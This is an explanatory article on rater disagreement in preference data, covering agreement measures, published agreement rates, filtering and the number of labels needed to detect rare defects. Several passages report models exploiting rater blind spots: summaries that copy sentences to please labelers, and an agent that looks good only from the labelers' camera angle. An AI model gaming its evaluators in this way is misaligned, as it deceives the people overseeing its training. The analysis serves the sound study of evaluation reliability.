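# Rater disagreement and label noise in preference data: which language-model failures they hide

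## What does a preference label record, and what can disagreement mean?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers train language models on these labels, in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and also compare models by counting how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's. Two raters who see the same pair often choose differently, sometimes because one was careless, sometimes because their tastes differ, and sometimes because one saw a fault that the other missed. These cases look alike in the data, but they have different implications for whether a model has a defect.

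### From a prompt to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3. Customers wrote most of the prompts. A contractor, one of about forty who had passed a screening test, ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairwise labels. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model then scored the language model's new answers in place of the contractors. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the model it had started as.

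Rating interfaces differ from project to project. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales that allow a tie and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that forces a choice. Anthropic's researchers, like others, still reduced each judgment to a binary signal before training the reward model. That step discards the strength of the rater's preference, and the reason for the preference was usually never recorded. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

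That one bit combines several judgments. The InstructGPT contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user meant and then weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and possible harm. Their instructions put helpfulness first for the training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, so a contractor who followed them could label the same pair in opposite ways at the two stages. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert adds that the single score also reflects tone, format, length and taste.

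To turn labels into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. To train the reward model is to search for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If 70% of raters prefer A on some pair, the lead that fits best is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

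Anyone who fits this formula accepts a theory of the rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out that theory. Every answer has a hidden value, which the rater perceives with random error. The rater picks whichever answer seems better, so raters often make mistakes on close pairs and rarely on lopsided ones. The usual application assumes that all raters share the same hidden values and judge with the same precision. The theory includes a coefficient for precision, but developers normally leave it at 1. They could not recover it from the labels alone, because sloppy raters judging a large difference produce the same labels as careful raters judging a small one. The survey also describes a 2017 variant in which raters follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so even a hopeless answer wins about one comparison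 in twenty. Under either version, a dissenting label counts as random error, even if the rater dissented because she had noticed something.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. With two options, raters who toss coins agree half the time, so 50% is the baseline. The baseline is higher when raters choose one option much more often than the other. For example, two raters who each label nearly every answer "no defect" will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the answers.

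Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each option, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

A veterinary example shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) took the verdicts of two examiners who had each judged, based on the left eye, whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. They then rebalanced the table by hand without changing the number of disagreements.

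| | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real verdicts | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Rebalanced | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |

Preference labels usually resemble the second row. When the two answers appear in random order and raters don't favor one side, each option wins about half the time and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one, so an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. Labels that flag a rare defect resemble the first row. Overall agreement there was 88%, but Kowalska and colleagues put the examiners' agreement at 94% on "yes" and only 22% on "no", the cases that mattered.

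### One split, several explanations

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains the physics correctly in four fluent paragraphs, but supports the explanation with an 1889 experiment on a Swiss glacier that never took place. Answer B is three plain sentences, all true. Ten raters label the pair, and seven choose A while three choose B.

Raters may disagree because someone in the minority or the majority made a mistake. Raters get tired, skim, or click the wrong side, and these mistakes are independent from one rater to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Ghafouri and colleagues think many ordinary quality comparisons meet these conditions. Value-laden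 comparisons often do not, and a rater may have no view on them but still have to choose. The paper calls these cases non-attitudes, a term from survey research. In a classic study of public opinion, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random replies.

The raters may also have wanted different things. Seven liked a full explanation, three liked a short one, and nobody thought about the glacier. This seems to be the most common explanation in practice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of disputed pairs from two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by cause. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, errors in an answer in 14% and 24%, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of each. A dispute could have several causes, and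 they were not easy to tell apart. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same pairs, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which dates to 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the country in its present form, with Sabah and Sarawak. They asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to locally relevant prompts, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, more than one answer won a majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since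 some gave coherent local or practical grounds for answers that a single-winner rule would have discarded.

On the remaining explanation, three of the ten raters noticed the invented experiment and marked A down for it, and the other seven missed it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this, noting that errors can be hard to detect, or that raters may weigh the errors they detect differently. But their 14% and 24% figures cannot measure how often raters miss errors, because they sampled pairs on which raters had disagreed, and a fabrication that every rater missed may cause no disagreement.

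The ten labels alone do not distinguish these explanations. Each label holds one bit, the split is seven to three in every case, and a reward model fitted to the pair gives A the same lead of about 0.85. Asking the raters more questions helps only partly. If they label the pair again a month later, different people will make random slips, but tastes will mostly persist. Raters who missed the problem with the glacier claim will mostly miss it again, since someone who did not check the claim the first time has no particular reason to check it the second. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent and still measure something other than what the developer intended.

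Screening the data for contradictions has the same problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes annotation errors, where the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, from legitimate disagreement, where raters give different grades but keep the same order. This is a sensible way to catch contradictions, but if seven raters prefer A and also grade it higher, their labels are consistent and pass the screen. Someone has to check the claim against the facts to find the fabrication. The textbook chapter *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common sources of error in preference data, and therefore recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of source documents.

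### Agreement is not accuracy

A high agreement rate does not establish that the labels are right. Suppose two panels judge the pair about the sky, and assume that B, the plain true answer, is better. On the first panel, everyone sees the fabrication, but each rater independently records the wrong label 10% of the time. This is the panel's error rate, η, the probability that a rater who can see the relevant difference still gets the label wrong. Two such raters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

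On the second panel, only one rater in ten notices the fabrication and chooses B, while the rest choose A because it reads better. Two of these raters also agree 82% of the time, by the same calculation, and they would always agree if nobody on the panel noticed the fabrication. Although 90% of the labels are right on the first panel and only 10% on the second, the agreement rate and kappa are the same for both.

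Adding raters widens the gap between the two panels. A majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time on the first panel and wrong about 97% of the time on the second. The first panel's mistakes are random error, which varies independently from rater to rater and so averages out, while the second panel's are shared error, which averaging preserves because most raters err in the same direction.

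Errors that raters share can enter preference data in several known ways. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which raters favoured assertive answers over factual ones because they could not easily judge the facts without outside help. They also describe an older case from control tasks, in which an agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from the labelers' camera angle. More labelers would not have helped, because they all saw the same view. Inconsistent raters can also lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their analysis of existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had added only random error, the means should have stayed roughly the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility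 that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, and that these distortions are correlated. A long shift, for example, could then cause shared error rather than scatter. So far, this is more a framework for auditing data than a measured effect.

### Subtle failures and the detection limit

The glacier is an example of a subtle failure, meaning a real defect that has little effect on raters' choices. A defect can be subtle because it is rare, because raters seldom notice it, or both. The noticing rate, s, is the probability that a rater notices a given defect in an answer that has it. It depends on both the rater and the defect. Most people notice an answer in the wrong language, but few notice a wrong drug dose unless they know the drug. The defect's frequency and its noticing rate multiply, so if a model invents a source in 2% of its answers and one rater in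 ten notices, the defect changes at most about two labels in a thousand, however serious the consequences for someone who relies on the source.

Two labels in a thousand are easily obscured by random error in the other 998. The preference margin, δ, is how far the probability of preferring one model's answers is from one half, and a subtle failure shifts it only slightly. The detection limit of a set of labels is the smallest margin or failure rate that can be distinguished from zero using those labels. It is defined only after someone sets the acceptable risks of reporting a difference that does not exist and of missing a real one.

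The InstructGPT evaluation ran into such a limit. Besides giving overall judgments, contractors marked yes or no for particular faults. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, they flagged made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. They flagged other faults, including harmful advice and violent content, so rarely that Ouyang and colleagues could not find statistically significant differences between their models. There were too few labels to tell whether the models were equally safe on those counts or one was several times worse than another.

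## How often do raters agree about language-model answers?

In the best-documented projects, two people choosing between two language-model answers picked the same one 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are averages over easy and hard pairs, and they can change a lot depending on how developers treat ties and disputed pairs.

### The measured rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) provides an early measurement of agreement. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on several writing tasks. Labelers working through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. In one task they chose the most positive continuation of a book passage, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post. To check the labels, two of the paper's authors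 each answered 100 questions that five labelers had already answered.

The two authors chose the same output 62% of the time on sentiment and 61% on summaries. Labelers agreed with each other only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The paper's main text gives these lower figures as the agreement between authors and labelers, but a more detailed appendix table lists that agreement as 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. The table is probably right, since it lists every pairing separately with a margin of error.

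Labelers judging summaries may have agreed with each other more often than with Ziegler and colleagues. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be due to chance, but it fits the trained model's behavior. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and did not mention copying. Some labelers apparently checked whether a summary copied the post, as a quick way to confirm that it was accurate. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of posts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. If many labelers took the same shortcut, they made the same error.

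The following year, a team with many of the same members had labelers compare two summaries at a time instead of four (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). The team trained labelers on a common set of examples, told them which summary the researchers had preferred and why, and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the main evaluation. On a subset that the researchers had also labeled, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time. The earlier gap between the two groups had closed, but the margins of error overlap, so these results are not evidence that labelers judged better than researchers.

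Part of the rise from 46% to 72% comes from giving raters two options instead of four, which makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa corrects for this. If raters choose every option equally often, the researchers' 61% agreement on four-way choices corresponds to a kappa of 0.48, and their 73% on two-way choices to 0.46, so they were about equally consistent in both projects. The labelers' kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.44, a real improvement, although the summaries had also changed.

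Agreement rates were similar in the InstructGPT project, which covered a much wider range of tasks. The contractors who labeled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors to test whether the results held for new people, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group had not taken the screening test, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement. The test was designed partly to find people who were good at spotting harmful answers, and that skill doesn't require typical preferences.

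Anthropic reported a lower figure the same year for conversations with a chat assistant, where its researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The company selected workers for the quality of their writing and measured agreement afterwards. It told them to reward honest answers but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred answers with broken links.

More recent datasets collect several labels for every pair. In MultiPref, four raters compare two answers, may call a tie, and say whether the better answer is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores is the preference. In a 2025 study of disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues used the individual labels to calculate weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. NVIDIA, which produced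 the HelpSteer datasets, reports far higher values for the released data, 0.878 for HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for its successor, HelpSteer3.

The table collects these figures. The last column converts percentage agreement to kappa, assuming that raters choose all options equally often. The four NVIDIA and MultiPref rows instead show the published weighted kappa, which is not strictly comparable with the other values because it counts near misses as partial agreement.

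| Dataset | Raters compared | Options | Ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Labelers | 4 | Must pick one | 38% | 0.17 |
| Same | Author and labeler | 4 | Must pick one | 44% | 0.25 |
| Same | Authors | 4 | Must pick one | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Labelers | 4 | Must pick one | 46% | 0.28 |
| Same | Author and labeler | 4 | Must pick one | 38% | 0.17 |
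| Same | Authors | 4 | Must pick one | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers | 2 | Excluded | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Same | Researchers | 2 | Excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same | Researcher and labeler | 2 | Excluded | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training contractors | 2 | Not specified | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Same | Second group | 2 | Not specified | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | No ties; weakest preferences dropped from the dataset | about 63% | 0.26 |
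| MultiPref | Four raters per pair | Graded | Allowed | – | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | Three to five per pair | Graded | Equal scores | – | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, released | After filtering | Graded | – | – | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3, released | After filtering | Graded | – | – | 0.890 |

### How ties and filters change the figure

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. Both name a winner on 60 pairs, and they name the same one on 45 of those. Both call a tie on five pairs, and only one of them calls a tie on the other 35. The raters agree on 50% of all pairs, but on 75% (45 of 60) if every pair that either rater called a tie is left out. The agreement expected by chance is also lower when a tie is a third option.

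Stiennon and colleagues use the second method, leaving out comparisons on which either rater was indifferent. Most of these are close calls, on which raters would have agreed least if forced to choose. The resulting rate is how often raters agree when both have a preference.

Some sources instead report the share of pairs on which any raters disagreed, which depends on the number of raters. If any two raters agree 73% of the time and all pairs are equally difficult, two raters will disagree on 27% of pairs, three on about 40%, and four on about 50%. Zhang and colleagues used a measure of this kind and found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They counted a pair if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. MultiPref had four raters compare answers directly, while HelpSteer2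 had three to five raters score them one at a time, so the gap does not show that MultiPref's raters were less careful.

Filtering has the largest effect. The released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. It contains about 10,000 pairs, roughly one-sixth fewer than the 12,000 or so that Zhang and colleagues had when they included everything. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three annotations on each pair that agreed most, then dropped pairs that still had large disagreements.

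Keeping only the labels that agree most can produce high agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will choose the same one, so the three labels that agree most are always unanimous. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, although the labels contain no information. With three options (A, B or a tie), the effect is weaker but still large. Two of the three kept labels match about 75% of the time, compared with 33% without this selection.

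HelpSteer's raters agreed well above chance even before filtering, with a kappa of 0.389. Kappa after filtering was 0.878, though some of the difference may come from how the preferences were calculated. The filtered kappa also partly reflects the filter itself, and it does not predict how often two new raters would agree on a new pair. The filter can also remove the most useful labels. If two out of five raters notice the invented glacier experiment in the answer about the blue sky, the filter keeps the three labels that agree most, which come from the raters who missed it.

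Stiennon and colleagues tested a version of filtering and found little support for it, although it is a reasonable idea for a developer who wants clean training data and doesn't need an accurate estimate of disagreement. Labels that raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help either. To choose between reward models, they used only labels above a confidence threshold, set so that labelers would be expected to agree with researchers 80% of the time. Accuracy on such a test set measures performance on the clearer comparisons.

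Quality control can have the same bias during collection. In the 2019 project, Scale AI monitored its freelancers with test questions that several trusted labelers had already answered the same way. Freelancers who failed these questions had probably been careless or misunderstood the task. Passing them shows much less about how someone handles comparisons on which trusted labelers disagreed.

### Agreement falls as answers become alike

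Agreement also varies with the pair being compared, which the averages don't show. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary from a model trained only on human examples and one written by the Reddit post's author. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries sampled from a single model trained with reinforcement learning. After correcting for chance, agreement fell from 0.6 to 0.3. Labelers' agreement covered a similar range, from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

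These figures are rounded and the paper gives no margins of error, but the drop is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If all pairs in a group had the same difference in score, the better answer would need a lead of about 2.1 points for 80% agreement and about 1.2 for 65%. The same group of researchers judged both times, so the drop reflects the pairs more than the people. The hard pairs may still have a better answer, and researchers who had discussed comparisons with each other agreed on about 95% of those comparisons.

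Training relies heavily on pairs of answers that are hard to compare. During reinforcement learning, the language model learns from which of its own answers to a prompt score higher, so the reward model has to tell these answers apart. A reward model that ranks a good model's answers above a poor model's can still be bad at this. Developers also have to keep collecting labels on new answers, because a reward model trained only on an older model's output becomes unreliable once the new model writes differently.

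In many of the pairs that raters see, both answers come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on outputs sampled from a single model, and said that agreement was low partly because those outputs were similar, even among people who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. Anthropic's crowdworkers also often chose between two answers from the same model, and for several weeks the company retrained its models about once a week and gave the workers the new versions.

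A preference dataset that mixes human-written text with answers from early and late models will contain many easy pairs, so its overall agreement rate can overstate the quality of the labels that matter most for further training. Judging how well raters can steer the current model requires the agreement rate on pairs from that model, which developers rarely publish separately. In evaluation, the overall rate can likewise overstate how reliably raters compare a new version with a predecessor that writes almost identically.

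### What raters disagree about

Similar answers make disagreement more likely, but similarity alone doesn't explain what raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 disputed pairs from each of their two datasets and derived ten categories of causes, which they grouped into ambiguous tasks, style, refusals and errors. A pair can have more than one cause, so the shares of pairs add up to about 160%.

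| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other acts it out | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two ways of laying out a comparison of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
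| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether any physical discipline of a pet is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | A garbled sum that one answer declines to solve | 4% | 4% |
| Refusing or complying | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
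| Errors | A wrong method for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

With about 100 pairs per dataset, a share of 20% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. The difference is larger for two kinds of refusal, which caused a fifth of the disputes in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, presumably because the prompts differed. Adding sensitive prompts to a dataset is likely to produce disputes about how to decline, even among raters who agree that the model should decline.

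Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that it is wrong to treat dissent as noise. Their evidence for the first claim is suggestive but incomplete, because they examined only disputed pairs. Model answers often differ in length and format even when raters agree. To show that length causes disputes, one would also need to know how often answers differ in length on undisputed pairs. If that share were also around 40%, as it is on disputed pairs, length would not explain the disputes. Even if raters disagreed only because of random mistakes, some disputed pairs would still differ in style, and a researcher could mistake that difference for the cause.

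On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater significantly preferred the first answer and another significantly preferred the second. Hesitation alone explains these cases poorly, because a rater who hesitates between two nearly equal answers would usually express a slight preference. Some could still come from a rater clicking the wrong side or noticing a serious error that the other missed.

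Ziegler and colleagues had run into the same problem when they labeled summaries themselves. Each of the four options usually had some fault, and the rater had to decide whether an omission was worse than a clumsy sentence or a repeated point. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may readily agree that both are faults. This format would also record the reason for a judgment.

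### When a rater disagrees with herself

A rater may also contradict her own earlier label, and how often this happens is a useful benchmark for disagreement between raters. If equally careful raters made only random errors, a rater who had forgotten her earlier label would match it as often as she matched a colleague's. If she matched her own label much more often, the raters would have to differ in some stable way, such as in taste or the ability to notice a defect.

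Measuring how consistently a person rates requires showing them the same item more than once, which developers rarely do. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared each person's ratings for similar prompts in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful various prompts are, both on 100-point scales. The researchers paired prompts with similar meanings using a language model that converts text into vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They counted an inconsistency when the same person's ratings for the two prompts in a pair differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a typical rater's scores.

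By this definition, 36% of the 673 PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is less certain because the paper reports 20% of 683 comparisons as inconsistent in its main table, but 55% of about 44,000 in a robustness check at the same threshold. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her own similar pairs.

The main weakness is that similar prompts may deserve different ratings. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, the first prompt asks about cruelty to a cat in general terms, while the second asks for injuries and the animal's decline. About two-thirds of the counted inconsistencies seem to come from these four pairs, based on the paper's breakdown. A 15-point gap in these pairs could reflect careful reading.

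The remaining three pairs provide a better test because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent. Across these pairs, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 24% for two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, and 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives. The reactor requests received average ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the choices are debatable. For example, one Goldman Sachs question asks about senior executives' degrees, while the other asks about the chief executive's education.

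In PRISM, the researchers also found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. These examples show that one person's scores can change greatly, but not how often this happens, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. Some of the identical exchanges may also have come up in different conversations, where the same answer could be more or less welcome.

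The finding that filtering changes 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm relies on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models assign the PluriHarms prompts to themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. Demographic and psychological characteristics barely predicted a rater's ratio.

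Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other raters did. To simulate a small labeling project, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above the midpoint of the scale as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

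This measure has a problem similar to that of the prompt pairs. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all a 95. A rater who scores nearly everything on a theme as extremely harmful also has little room to vary at the top of the scale. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore be partly an artefact, although dividing by each rater's own variance should reduce this effect. The result is evidence that the choice of raters can change the verdict, and weaker evidence that the stricter raters were more reliable.

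Showing raters exactly the same items again would avoid most of these difficulties. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each rater's items be repeats, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each one reappears. In their example, this would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Repeats would catch raters who answer at random, but not those who miss the same defect twice.

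## How small a difference can a set of noisy labels detect?

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chat assistant. Version B writes exactly as well as version A, except that 2% of its answers cite a source that does not exist. Raters see one answer from each version and choose the better one. When an answer cites an invented source, they notice it 30% of the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting that B is worse, the developer needs about 632,000 labels. Random rater error only about doubles that number. The number is large mostly because the defect is rare and raters usually miss it.

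The 2% and 30% are illustrative, but the calculation that gets 632,000 from them applies to any defect and any set of labels.

### From agreement to error rate

Developers rarely know which label is right, so they cannot count a rater's mistakes directly. They can estimate the error rate, η, from how often raters agree, if they accept some strong assumptions. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that all raters find it with the same probability q = 1 − η on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

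agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed about 73% of the time, which implies q ≈ 0.84 and η ≈ 0.16. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which implies q ≈ 0.755 and η ≈ 0.245.

Any of these assumptions can fail. The most serious failure is a lack of independence, because when raters make the same errors, the formula counts their agreement as accuracy. The equation also has a second solution, which is q = 0.16 for 73% agreement. Choosing the higher solution assumes that the majority is right.

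The formula also overstates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. If raters are always right on half the pairs and guess at random on the rest, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives a q of 0.85, although their true average accuracy is 0.75.

Differences in skill between individual raters matter less, because the formula still recovers their average accuracy if the developer pairs raters at random from one pool. It is inaccurate when the two raters come from groups with different skill, as may be true of Anthropic's figure. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 69% of the time.

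Differences in taste, by contrast, make the formula overestimate the error rate. Suppose 70% of raters prefer long answers, 30% prefer short ones, and nobody makes a labeling mistake. Two raters picked at random will agree, on average, on 58% of pairs that differ in length. The formula then gives an error rate of 30%, even though there are no errors.

### From error rate to number of labels

Random error pulls the results toward 50%. Suppose that raters who never slipped would prefer A in a share 1/2 + δ₀ of comparisons. If they record the wrong label with probability η, the share becomes

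(1/2 + δ₀)(1 − η) + (1/2 − δ₀)η = 1/2 + δ₀(1 − 2η)

so the margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. With an η of 0.16, a 60% preference turns into 56.8%. With an η of 0.245, it turns into 55.1%.

The developer then has to tell this smaller margin from chance. Even if the two versions were identical, the labels would rarely split exactly in half. With n independent labels, the share that favors A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points for 100 labels and half a point for 10,000. The usual test declares a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which limits false alarms to 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it declares a difference when there really is one. To reach 90% power, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold. The smallest detectable margin is therefore

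δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

and the number of labels needed to detect a given margin is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This formula is standard in statistics. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same one for preference labels, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version for scores of any kind. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines whether language models favor their own answers to medical questions, reports that telling a 65% win rate from 50% takes about 114 observations. The formula gives 117, which is slightly too high because it uses the standard error at 50%, and the standard error is smaller at 65%.

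Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. Power matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% reduces that number by only about a quarter.

Because random error multiplies the margin by 1 − 2η, it multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Under the assumptions above, (1 − 2η)² equals twice the agreement rate, minus one, which is also kappa when raters choose both options equally often. In that case, random error multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/kappa.

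| Agreement | Error rate η | Share of margin that remains | Labels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 77% | 1.7 |
| 77% | 0.13 | 73% | 1.9 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 68% | 2.2 |
| 65% | 0.23 | 55% | 3.3 |
| 63% | 0.245 | 51% | 3.8 |

If Anthropic's crowdworkers were right only 69% of the time, the multiplier for their labels would be about 6.8 instead of 3.8. That would be expensive, but a developer with a large budget could afford it.

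### A defect in 2% of answers

In the example, the rater comes across an invented source and notices it in 2% × 30%, or 0.6%, of comparisons. She then chooses A with probability 0.84, because she still records the wrong label 16% of the time. In the other 99.4% she sees nothing wrong, and since the two versions write equally well, she chooses each half the time. A's share of the labels is 0.994 × 0.5 + 0.006 × 0.84, or 50.2%. If f is the fraction of B's answers with the defect and s is the noticing rate, the margin is

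δ = f × s × (1 − 2η) / 2

which comes to about 0.002. Dividing 2.63 by the square of this margin gives about 632,000 labels. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Margin δ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 | 632,000 |
| Raters make no random errors | 0.0030 | 292,000 |
| Raters notice every invented source | 0.0068 | 57,000 |
| All prompts trigger the defect | 0.102 | 250 |

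Rarity increases the number of labels needed far more than any other factor. A defect in one answer out of fifty shrinks the margin fiftyfold, which multiplies the number of labels by 2,500. A noticing rate of 30% multiplies it by about 11, and random error by 2.2. A developer would still need 292,000 labels if the raters were perfectly consistent, but only a few hundred from ordinary raters if the developer could guess which prompts trigger the defect.

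The same formulas give the detection limit for a fixed number of labels. The last two columns show the smallest failure rate the developer could detect with 90% power when η is 0.16.

| Labels | Smallest margin | A's share of labels | Failure rate if 30% notice | Failure rate if all notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 55.1% | 50% | 15% |
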